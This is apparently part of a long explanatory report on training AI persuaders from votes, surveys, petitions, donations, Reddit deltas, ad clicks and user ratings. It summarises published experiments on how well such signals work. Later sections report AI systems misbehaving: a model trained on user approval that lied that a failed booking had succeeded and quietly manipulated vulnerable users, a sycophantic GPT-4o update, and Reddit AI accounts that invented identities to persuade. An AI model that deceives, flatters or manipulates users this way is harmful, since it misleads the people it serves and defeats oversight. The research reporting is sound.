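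When voters received the competence message by both mail and phone, the mayor's official vote share rose by 4.1 points compared with precincts that received nothing. The gain was 9.5 points when measured by surveys asking voters how they had voted. The message about values had much weaker effects on votes, as did mail without phone calls. Both messages changed what people believed about the candidates, so a model rewarded for changing beliefs could have learned to use either, even though only the competence message won a meaningful number of votes.

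Arezzo shows that a campaign can get a training signal from official results, but that a whole city provides little information. After an election with tens of thousands of voters, the lesson was roughly to talk about competence and to phone people as well as write to them. The conditions were also unusually good, because Italian campaigns rarely used phone banks and the main challenger's campaign made no competing calls. In a city where voters got several calls a day, the same message might have had much less effect.

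Precinct experiments are less precise than the number of voters suggests, because neighbourhoods differ. A precinct full of young families may vote heavily for libraries whatever the campaign does. Past results allow for some of this, but not all. Suppose that after this adjustment, precincts still typically differ from one another by about 3 points for reasons that have nothing to do with the message. The sample-size formula then works with precincts in place of voters:

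precincts per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² / d²

with d now in percentage points. If the library campaign's city has 40 precincts and half of them receive the message, the smallest effect it can reliably detect is about 2.7 points. Adding more voters to each precinct would help only a little. The campaign needs more precincts, which means running the same experiment in other cities.

A larger experiment by Rogers and Middleton, which Kalla and Broockman include in their analysis, tested mail about twelve ballot measures by assigning precincts at random. The estimated effects ranged from −0.25 to 2.8 points, and nine of the twelve were clearly above zero, including 1.6 points on a property-tax measure. One election can therefore produce several useful results if the ballot has several questions. A campaign could even randomly assign precincts separately for each question, so that the same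 precinct helped to test both a library message and a school message.

For most of these measures, the confidence interval extended about 1 to 1.4 points either side of the estimate. With a margin of 1 point, a direct comparison of two messages could reliably detect a difference of about 1.4 points. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points would take about 49 experiments of the same size. They could all take place on one election day, but together they would show only which of two messages was better.

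Combining races also changes what the campaign learns, because a message about one city's library can't be sent word for word to voters in another. The experiments would have to compare kinds of message, such as those that stress cost and those that stress children's reading. The pooled result would help only if the kind that worked better in one city tended to work better in others. In general elections, Kalla and Broockman found no sign that effects differed between studies by more than chance would explain. That may mean there is little difference for a model to learn, although many of the studies were too small to detect one.

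A campaign may learn more from experiments about whom to contact than about what to say. Working America used early experiments to find groups of voters who seemed open to persuasion, then sent its canvassers to them. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls, past experience and intuition. The result is less secure than those from the randomised experiments because it comes from comparing how contacted and uncontacted voters changed over time. It also relied on surveys, not ballots. Still, an AI system could use the same method, and would have to learn only which groups respond, not which of thousands of possible messages works best.

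At most, a training process might draw on a national organisation that could run experiments in 100,000 American precincts on the same day. If precincts still differed by 3 points after adjustment, detecting a one-point difference between two messages would take about 280 precincts, so the organisation could make about 350 such comparisons. It could make 14 if the difference were 0.2 points. If a message made a one-point difference only among the 10% of people who engaged with it, the precinct average would move by 0.1 points, and the organisation could make three comparisons. Long ballots or accepting less certainty could multiply these numbers.

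A few hundred comparisons every two years might help a party choose between broad strategies, but they are far too few to teach a model to write better messages by trial and error. They would be more useful for testing a model already trained on a more plentiful kind of data. The party could send the old version's messages to some precincts and the new version's to others.

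## Whether stated opinions predict votes and actions

A party that used precinct results only to test a finished model would still need other data to train it, usually the opinions people state before and after talking with an AI. These data can help a campaign only if messages that change stated opinions also change how people vote or act.

### Asking before and after

Suppose the library campaign pays 2,000 residents to take a survey. They all rate their support for the tax from 0 to 100. A random half then talk with an AI that argues for the tax, while the other half, the control group, talk with an AI about something unrelated, such as recycling. Everyone then rates their support again. If average support goes from 50 to 58 in the first group and from 50 to 51 in the control group, the belief shifts are 8 points and 1 point, and the persuasion effect is the difference, 7 points.

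A campaign needs a control group because people's answers can change on their own. Someone who answers 100 on a 100-point scale can only give the same answer or a lower one the second time. Before Canada's 2025 election, some supporters of Mark Carney said they were certain to vote, then talked with an AI that argued for Carney and encouraged them to vote. Afterwards they were 1.2 points less certain on average. The AI probably didn't cause the drop. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, who ran the experiment, attribute a similar drop in Poland to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to be less extreme the second time (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Training the AI on the change alone would have penalised it for the drop.

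Asking beforehand also makes the comparison much more precise, because people's second answers stay close to their first. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, a model based mainly on people's first answers explained 94% of the variation in their second ones, leaving an error of typically about 10.5 points per person. With that much noise, the sample-size formula requires about 1,700 people per group to detect a one-point shift on the 0–100 scale, compared with 39,200 to detect a one-point difference in votes. A point on a rating scale isn't the same as a percentage point of the vote, but the gap in sample size shows why opinions are so much easier to learn from.

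A control group doesn't solve every problem. Only the people who read the AI's argument for the tax know which answer the researchers might want. If some of them raise their ratings to be agreeable, the campaign will count this as persuasion. Participants are also paid to keep reading, whereas a voter can ignore a text. Participants answer while the arguments are fresh, and they don't have to act on their answers.

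### Elections in three countries

Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion before three national elections. Between late August and early November 2024, 2,306 Americans rated their preference from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). They then had a short text conversation with an AI that argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random, and rated their preference again. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada, with Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, with Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki.

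These experiments had no neutral control group. They compared people who talked with one candidate's AI with people who talked with the other's.

| Election | Gap in preference, 0–100 scale (95% confidence interval) | Increase in people saying they would vote for the AI's candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1 points, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
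| Poland, 2025, first round | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The two AIs pushed people in opposite directions, so if both were equally persuasive, the effect of one AI compared with none would be about half the difference between their effects.

The effect on stated votes also depended on the question. When the researchers asked the same Poles how they would vote in a runoff between the two men, the effect for Nawrocki was 13.3 points, about twice the first-round figure. A campaign that used stated votes as a reward would have to decide which answer to trust.

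The AI also tried to persuade people who already supported its candidate to vote, and people who supported the other candidate not to. In the United States, its candidate's supporters became about 2.5 points more likely to say they would vote, but the researchers detected no decrease among the other candidate's supporters.

The same team ran a test closer to the library campaign's situation, on 501 people in Massachusetts shortly before the state voted on legalising psychedelics. Among people without strong views, those who talked with an AI arguing for Yes ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those whose AI argued for No. Strong opponents who talked with an AI ended up 14.8 points more favourable than strong opponents in a control group. There were only 99 strong opponents, and the true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. Views on the related subject of cannabis barely moved,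 which shows that people weren't simply agreeing with everything. But someone who wanted to please the researchers would also have changed only their answers on the topic they had discussed.

These effects are much larger than Kalla and Broockman's average of 3.2 percentage points for real ballot measures. Some of the difference may be real, since the people in Massachusetts were paid for their attention, but we can't tell from the survey how much of it would have appeared in actual votes.

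Fading explains part of the gap for presidential elections. About 34% of the shift in Americans' preferences remained after 41 days. Right after the conversations, the share of people who said they would vote for the AI's candidate had risen by 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. If voting intentions fade at the same rate as preferences, those gains would shrink to about 0.7 and 0.5 points after six weeks. That is near the top of Kalla and Broockman's estimated range for human campaigning before general elections, −0.29 to 0.55 points. The AI may therefore be somewhat more effective than a canvasser, or it may be no more effective.

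### What the referees objected to

A referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) pointed out that the study had not measured real behaviour, such as turnout or donations. In replies that *Nature* published with the article, David Rand, the corresponding author, and his colleagues said they had deliberately explained the study to participants before the election so as not to affect real votes. They accepted that they had therefore measured only what people reported, not what they did. Even if ballots had been public, they would not have shown reliably how many votes the dialogues could win, because the researchers had tried to undo the effect before anybody voted.

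Referees also worried that people who agree to chat with an AI may be unusually open to its arguments. The researchers agreed, and added that a real campaign would struggle to get voters to have these conversations, particularly the other side's supporters, who had moved the most. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This could have made some wary and others more obliging, and nobody knows which reaction was more common.

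Another referee doubted that moving from 100 to 98 on a scale means much. The researchers pointed to their separate question about vote choice, which showed shifts of about two points in the United States. This answers the objection about the scale well, but answers about vote choice are also self-reports. Another complaint was that the team tested dozens of outcomes without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck. The published tables include this correction, and the shifts in preference remain clear in all three countries.

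Berkman Klein Center's *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that conversations with AI can "meaningfully change voter attitudes and voting intentions", which their data support. In their reply to the referees, they also argued that AI models could influence election outcomes if a campaign used them on a large scale. That depends on people voting as they said they would, which the experiments didn't test.

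### Real petitions

Researchers can get closer to behaviour by asking people to do something that leaves a record. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, by Tappin and four colleagues, reports two experiments with 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Each person rated their support for a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, tree protection or the welfare of pigs. Some then talked for about seven minutes with an AI instructed to get them to sign the petition without revealing this aim. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral subject.

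Afterwards, people who said they were willing to sign could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation, and submit the form. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. Signing takes little effort, but more than moving a slider, and signers can expect emails for some time.

The AI raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, it also got people to give an extra 4.9% of their bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. It had less success with a dull task in which each click raised a few pence. People made 2.3 more clicks out of a possible 100, and the difference was no longer clear when the researchers left out one petition about child poverty. The AI seems to have been better at getting people to do something once than at getting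 them to keep doing it.

Tappin and colleagues then checked whether the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The first experiment used 15 versions of the conversation, combining each of five AI models with three kinds of instructions. The correlation between a version's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect positive relationship and 0 would be none. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

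Facts seem to explain much of the mismatch between changing opinions and getting signatures. In the first experiment, versions of the conversation from which people said they learned more also changed opinions more, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between learning and signing was −0.15. In the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the AI choose among all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7 points.

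Opinions also changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. Lin and colleagues saw something similar in the American election, where the AI won over opponents and made supporters more eager to vote. The library campaign could likewise persuade Carla, who opposes the tax, or get Ana, who already supports it, to vote. A survey about the tax would miss the effect on Ana because her opinion wouldn't change.

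### Can opinions pick the better message?

In these experiments, talking with a persuasive AI raised both support and signatures compared with talking about recycling, so opinion shifts correctly indicated that persuasion would increase signatures. But a training process has to choose between persuasive messages, and opinion shifts were little help in identifying which would get the most signatures. A reward model trained on opinion shifts in the second experiment would have favoured conversations full of facts about the issue, which were the least effective at getting signatures.

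The mistake would have mattered fairly little, however. The facts still produced 16.2 points, about two-thirds of the 23.7 that the best strategy achieved. All eight strategies fell within 7.5 points of one another, so a developer could have picked one at random and done well. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to train a much better persuader on opinions. It also suggests that a campaign that wants signatures may gain less from training than from getting more people to talk to the AI. Tappin and colleagues think that getting people to engage is probably the main bottleneck.

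The lack of a clear correlation is weaker evidence than you would expect from the number of participants, because each version or strategy counts as a single data point. With 15 data points, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.55, and with eight, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.60 to 0.79. The experiments therefore can't rule out a fairly strong relationship between changing opinions and changing behaviour.

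Noise also makes a relationship harder to see. Each version in the first experiment had only about 430 people, so chance alone could easily move its signing rate by two points. If the true differences between versions were only a few points, such variation would hide much of the pattern. The researchers had planned the correlation test in advance only for the second experiment.

A narrow range of conversations has the same effect. All of these versions came from capable AI models with sensible instructions. If the researchers had included some rude or incoherent ones, those would probably have done badly on both measures, and the correlation would have gone up. Early in training, a model might produce many bad messages, and stated opinions could help filter them out. The opinions would become less useful as the messages improved, which is when a developer most needs an accurate reward.

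The finding about facts is more reliable than the correlations because it compares large groups of people and appeared in both experiments. The results support the conclusion that presenting many facts changes opinions more than other approaches do, but does not produce more signatures. They do not establish that opinions and behaviour are unrelated.

Voting may also differ from signing, because someone who already planned to vote and now prefers the other side only has to mark a different box. Opinions might therefore predict vote choice better than they predict signatures. Signatures might be a better guide to turnout, since signing and turning out both require a supporter to act. Nobody has tested this with an AI persuader and real ballots.

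Older research suggests that whether AI appears as persuasive as people can depend on the measure used. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 experiments comparing AI and human communicators. It reports that the two were equally good at changing attitudes and actual behaviour, but that AI was worse at changing what people said they intended to do. Someone who looked only at intentions would have underrated AI. The systems in those experiments were much weaker than current ones, so the ranking is out of date.

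### Donations and professional fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a revised version of their paper on expert persuaders, compared AI with professionals on both opinions and money. In one experiment, 19 canvassers from a British firm discussed policy with members of the public by text. The canvassers, who were paid £140 an hour and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved opinions by 6.9 points compared with a control group. AI moved opinions 5.9 points further than the canvassers did.

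The researchers then had 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK ask for donations to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for years. After a conversation with a canvasser, an AI or a neutral chatbot, each participant could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Participants didn't know whether they were talking with a person or a machine. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

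Compared with the neutral conversation, the canvassers raised giving by 6.6% of the bonus and the AI raised it by 21.3% of the bonus. The AI persuaded a slightly larger share of people to give, but it raised more mainly because its donors gave larger amounts.

The control group addresses one of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms of an earlier test, that people often give to charity without any persuasion. Their criticism about stakes still applies, because participants could lose at most a pound that the researchers had just given them, whereas AppcoUK's real donors to Save the Children had given about £36 each on average. The canvassers also had to type, so they couldn't use their voices or faces.

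The experiment mostly supports the view that a shortage of outcome data doesn't matter much. The researchers gave a general-purpose model a strategy to follow, without training it on donations, and it beat professionals. Data on behaviour still played a part, because the strategy had worked in the petition experiments. But a person read those results and wrote the instructions, which takes far less data than reinforcement learning.

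The study also gives some support to the view that feedback is plentiful. Participants earned about £12 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation with a £1 bonus would cost about £3. A developer could use the donation as the training reward and pay little more than for a stated opinion. The resulting model would be good at persuading people to donate small sums they had just received, but it is unclear whether this would help it win votes.

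Comparing stated opinions would have identified the right winner here, since AI beat canvassers on both measures. This is consistent with the petition results, because a rough measure can detect a large difference but fail on a small one. AI had a large lead over the canvassers, while the strategies for winning signatures had similar results. The instructions also differed between the two experiments, so the comparison isn't exact.

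### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated the issues again, typically ten months after their conversations. For these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

Answers given straight after a conversation therefore overstated AI's lasting effect almost sevenfold. They still put AI and humans in the right order, because AI remained 1.5 points ahead at the follow-up. Training depends more on the order of the effects than on their size, so this is mildly encouraging for a developer who can't wait ten months for a reward. But the follow-up compared two very different kinds of persuader, so it doesn't show that immediate answers can be used to rank two similar messages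 by how well their effects will last.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain if participants were only saying what the researchers wanted to hear. That is a fair argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but it does little to explain the 11 points that disappeared, which could have been either real changes of mind that wore off or polite answers. The researchers also hadn't planned the follow-up when they registered the original experiments.

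About four and a half months later, the people in the donation experiment got another £1 to keep or give away. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this second decision. The charity still received the first donations, but a campaign that wants something later, such as a vote in November, can't assume that getting people to act today will help.

### The Reddit experiment

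The flaws of paid surveys would matter less if researchers could watch people change their minds in ordinary life. A team at the University of Zurich tried this on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a mark called a delta to a comment that changes their mind. According to The Decoder, the team's AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas, or one for every 13 comments.

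A delta has many of the properties of a good training signal. It often arrives soon after the comment, it applies to one comment, and the person who awards it isn't paid to read the discussion. Users didn't know about the experiment, so they couldn't have been trying to please the researchers.

A delta is still only something a user says, and a user might award one for an interesting point without changing their mind about the main question. People who post on this forum have also asked to be challenged, so they may be unusually easy to persuade. A human comment might have persuaded some of the same people. Nobody followed these users to see whether they voted, donated or did anything else differently.

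The experiment became notorious because the team hadn't asked anyone's permission. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The AI invented these personal stories to change people's minds, and some readers believed they were real. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" and said that it had caused harm. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it.

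Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university said it was investigating and that the results would not be published.

The invented identities also weaken the experiment as a test of argument. If a user gave a delta to a supposed trauma counsellor, the claim to experience may have persuaded them more than the reasoning did. A model trained on such deltas could learn to lie about who it is to persuade people.

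Researchers can get consent without revealing everything in advance. In the petition experiments, people agreed to take part in a study and learned only afterwards that the AI had been trying to persuade them, and the researchers still got real signatures. But people who agree to a study know they are being observed, so researchers can't fully reproduce the conditions on Reddit without deceiving people who never agreed to take part. A developer who wanted deltas for training could use those that the forum's users have been awarding one another for years, without deceiving anybody.

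## Training on recorded human responses

The largest test of this kind of training used survey answers rather than deltas. In the *levers* study, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues recorded political conversations between British adults and AI models, trained a reward model on them, and tested it on new conversations. Some people took part more than once, so the 76,977 participants were 42,357 individuals.

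### From conversations to a reward model

The researchers began with 56,283 conversations, most of them with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Typically, a participant rated a policy, discussed it for about nine minutes with an AI that was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again.

The researchers cut each conversation into overlapping pieces: the first exchange, the first two, the first three, and so on. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict from each piece how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict the participant's next reply, whether the participant would give the latest message a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, quality of argument and empathy. The researchers wanted only the persuasion prediction, and added the other tasks to stop the model from memorising its training examples.

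During live conversations, an AI wrote 12 possible replies to each message from a participant, or 20 in the last experiment. The finished reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. Using this method, the library campaign would draft a dozen answers to Carla's complaint about her tax bill and send the one that a model predicts will shift her opinion the most.

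This isn't reinforcement learning, because the AI that writes the replies never changes. It writes as well or as badly at the end as it did at the start, and the reward model filters what it writes. Filtering offers some protection against Goodhart's law, since every reply is one that the AI might have sent anyway. It also limits the gain. If the persuasiveness of the possible replies follows a bell curve, the average gain from choosing one is about

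gain = m × ρ × σ

Here σ is how much the replies differ in persuasiveness, and ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and their actual persuasiveness. The multiplier m depends on the number of replies, and is 1.63 for 12 replies and 1.87 for 20. Doubling it from 1.63 would take about a thousand replies. Writing more replies therefore soon stops helping much, and a developer who wants a larger gain needs a more accurate reward model or more varied replies.

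The researchers also tried a simpler method, training AI models to imitate successful conversations. They predicted each participant's final opinion from their starting opinion, the issue, their politics and other characteristics. They then picked the quarter of conversations in which the participant's final opinion most exceeded the prediction, and trained the models on 9,270 of them.

### What the reward model gained

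The table shows how many points each model moved opinions on the 0–100 scale, compared with a control group. The Llama models are open, so anyone can download and modify them. The others are from OpenAI, except for Grok-3, which is from xAI.

| Model | Test in 2025 | Without reward model | With reward model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | March–April | 5.93 | 8.97 | 3.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | March–April | 7.64 | 9.76 | 2.12 |
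| GPT-3.5 | March–April | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | March–April | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | March–April | 11.44 | 11.50 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | April–May | 8.62 | 8.89 | 0.27 |
| Grok-3 | April–May | 9.05 | 9.66 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | April–May | 10.51 | 11.78 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | April–May | 11.76 | 12.74 | 0.98 |

Across the two open models, the reward model added 2.32 points (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75) to an effect of about 7.3 points. The smaller model became about 50% more persuasive and did at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. A campaign with a modest budget could therefore get a persuasive model without relying on a company that might refuse to supply one.

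Imitating successful conversations added only 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The likely reason is the same one that made Ben's and Elin's votes look alike. A participant whose opinion rises sharply may have been persuaded, or may have misread the scale the first time. The quarter of conversations with the largest rises will therefore include many in which the AI's words made little difference, and a model that imitates them copies these along with the persuasive ones. The reward model's data were equally noisy, but it was also trained on the failures, so it could learn what distinguished them from the successes. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

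The proprietary models gained an average of 0.63 points (0.21 to 1.05) on top of an effect of about 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models gained less because their developers had already trained them heavily, which makes their replies more alike. More similar replies mean a smaller σ in the formula, so choosing among them adds less.

In the April–May test, the two most persuasive models gained the most, and in the earlier test GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the table, gained nothing. The results therefore don't show that the gain shrinks steadily as models get more persuasive. These differences could easily be chance, since GPT-4.5 gained 0.06 points in one test and 1.27 in the other. The clearest divide in the table is between models that a company had prepared for the public and models that the researchers had given only basic training in conversation. A company's training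 on human approval may already have taught its models some of what the reward model was selecting for. The reward model may also be inaccurate at scoring replies that are better than most of those it was trained on, which would make ρ smaller too.

The test probably understates what a reward model could do. In each conversation, the researchers told the AI to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or presenting facts. All the candidate replies followed that strategy, so the reward model could only select the best reply within it, even if another strategy would have worked better.

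### What the data bought

The 56,283 conversations amount to about 24,000 per point of gain for the open models and 89,000 for the proprietary ones. At ten minutes per conversation and the $20 an hour that Barnes assumed, the whole dataset would cost about $188,000, or $81,000 per point for the open models.

These averages are only a rough guide to how much data the next point would require. The researchers trained on all their data at once, so nobody knows whether half as many conversations would have produced half the gain or nearly all of it. A developer also has to collect the data only once, and here the researchers used the same reward model for seven AI models. On the other hand, they needed about 41,000 more conversations to measure the gains, almost as many as they used for training.

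Written instructions made the AI more persuasive by about as much as the reward model did, at lower cost. Telling an AI to focus on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers had to run an experiment to learn which of their eight instructions worked best, but a campaign can now use that instruction for free. It could also combine the two methods, since the reward model added to the persuasiveness the AI already had from its instructions.

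Some of the gain would disappear before an election. When the researchers contacted participants again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. They didn't follow up on conversations that used the reward model. If its gain fades at the same rate, it would fall from 2.32 points to between 0.8 and 1.0 after a month.

A campaign would struggle to confirm such a small gain in an election, even if ballots were public. If one point on the opinion scale corresponded to one point of the vote, detecting a gain of 0.9 points would take about 48,000 conversations in each group, more than Vector Political had in total. A campaign can therefore have enough conversations to train on opinions long before it has enough to check the result against votes.

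### More claims, fewer of them true

Besides making the open models more persuasive, the reward model increased the number of checkable claims by 1.15 per conversation and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. In the proprietary models, it had a smaller effect on persuasiveness and didn't clearly change accuracy.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the AI models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information. The models tended to be more persuasive when their instructions led them to make more claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Across all combinations of model, training and instructions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

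But if each claim adds 0.3 points, the 1.15 extra claims account for only about 0.35 points, or 15%, of the reward model's 2.32-point gain. The reward model must mostly have been selecting replies for some other quality, such as how relevant their claims were to what the participant had just said. The 15% is a rough estimate because claims may add more in some conversations than in others.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. In one condition, the researchers told the larger Llama model that it could make up evidence whenever this would be more persuasive than the truth. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points compared with the ordinary instruction to use facts, and its persuasiveness fell by 0.7, which could be chance. Across all conditions, for a given number of claims, the conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive.

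The experiment with made-up evidence is a weak test, because inaccuracy rose by only 2.5 points even though the model was allowed to lie. The comparison across conditions is better evidence. If falsehoods are only a by-product, a developer could penalise them in the reward and lose little persuasiveness. Imitation training somewhat supports this, since it raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points without making the models less persuasive.

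Penalizing inaccurate claims might reduce an AI's persuasiveness more when it needs to make many claims. A topic such as a town's library budget has a limited number of true and relevant facts, and a model that has used them all can add more only by making them up. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate, so each participant heard about ten inaccurate claims. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten claims, of which 78% were accurate.

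The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions, personal information and training moved opinions by 15.9 points, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the average shift was 9.4 points, and 16% of claims were inaccurate. A July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues has slightly different figures for the most persuasive combinations, such as 29.7% inaccurate claims instead of 30.0%, but the same results for the reward model and for imitation.

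### Advertisements that get more clicks

Facebook can record far more responses than any survey, and its owner, Meta, has used them for reinforcement learning. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisers' text. The reward was the predicted click-through rate, the share of people shown an ad who click on it.

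The training data came from advertisers who had written several versions of the same ad. The versions had the same picture, title and target audience, so a difference in clicks should mostly reflect the words. The team kept versions that had at least 2,000 views and formed about 7 million pairs, marking the one with more clicks as the better of each pair. They then trained a reward model r so that

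probability that text A beats text B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a larger lead brings the probability closer to 100%. The team also tried training a model to predict each text's click-through rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts, which the training required.

Even the better reward model picked the winner of an unfamiliar pair only 57% of the time. Noise in the clicks is probably part of the reason. If 3.3% of people would click on one text and 3.1% on another, the better text would get more clicks only about 64% of the time after 2,000 views each, so even a perfect judge would often seem to be wrong. Facebook's system also shows versions that are doing well more often, and may show them to different people, so these comparisons weren't as clean as a randomised experiment.

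A judge that is right 57% of the time can still be useful if it can evaluate an enormous number of drafts. Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama with the usual formula but added a length penalty because the model tended to write longer and longer ads.

Training still ran into Goodhart's law. The reward model's scores kept rising, but the ads eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. The team went back to an earlier version of the model, which they chose by using a second reward model trained on different data and asking a few people which ads they preferred. A campaign would need the same kind of outside check, because the score it was training on would keep rising even if its ads got worse.

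Meta then ran a live test with 34,849 American advertisers from February to April 2024, randomly giving each either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good ads. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (about 3.3% versus 3.1%). This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%.

The advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that advertisers liked its suggestions. The extra versions also make the result harder to interpret. They gave Facebook's system more to choose from, so it would probably have found a better ad even if AdLlama's writing was no better on average. But many advertisers may have ignored the suggestions, in which case the effect on ads that used them would be larger than 6.7%.

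Jiang and colleagues say that advertisers usually want purchases rather than clicks, but that purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. They don't report whether AdLlama led to more purchases. An advertiser could find out by counting its sales, but a campaign can't check how individuals voted.

AdLlama was built from a small 2023 model and had only one round of training on old data. Jiang and colleagues suggest training it further on the results of its own ads, which would let it discover styles that no advertiser had tried. They also suggest using the method for public information, such as messages about vaccination, where the gap between a click and the intended outcome would be wider than it is for a shop's ads.

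### Answers that users approve of

Chatbot companies can collect approval as easily as Facebook collects clicks, by letting users rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The obvious risk is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. If Carla complains to a chatbot about the library tax, she may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that calls it an outrage and a thumbs-down to one that explains what the money is for.

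In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded a small Llama model for users' approval over several rounds of training. Other language models simulated the users, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such a reward, but not how real people would have rated the replies.

Approval rose, but the model's behaviour got worse within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user and the booking system returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what the system had returned, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead. In other settings, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and agreed with political opinions, however extreme.

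Williams and colleagues then made only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored no worse than before, and sometimes better.

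The researchers also tried mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training, which improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in some settings the model learned subtler manipulation instead.

The setup made targeting easier than it would be in real life. The researchers gave the vulnerable users backgrounds hinting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and few real users introduce themselves that way. They also acknowledge that some of their simulated feedback was unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of users who reward bad advice could be enough, and the 2% result supports this as long as the conversation contains signs of who those users are.

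A milder version of the problem reached ChatGPT users in 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later because the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

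Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Because the company had changed several things at once, it's unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. But the episode shows that a trial that measures users' approval can't reveal that a model has become sycophantic.

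### Answers that win public votes

Chatbot Arena, a public website, runs something closer to an election. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses millions of these votes to rank the models. These votes have almost everything useful for training that election ballots lack. Each vote arrives within minutes, applies to a particular pair of answers, and comes from someone who has just read both.

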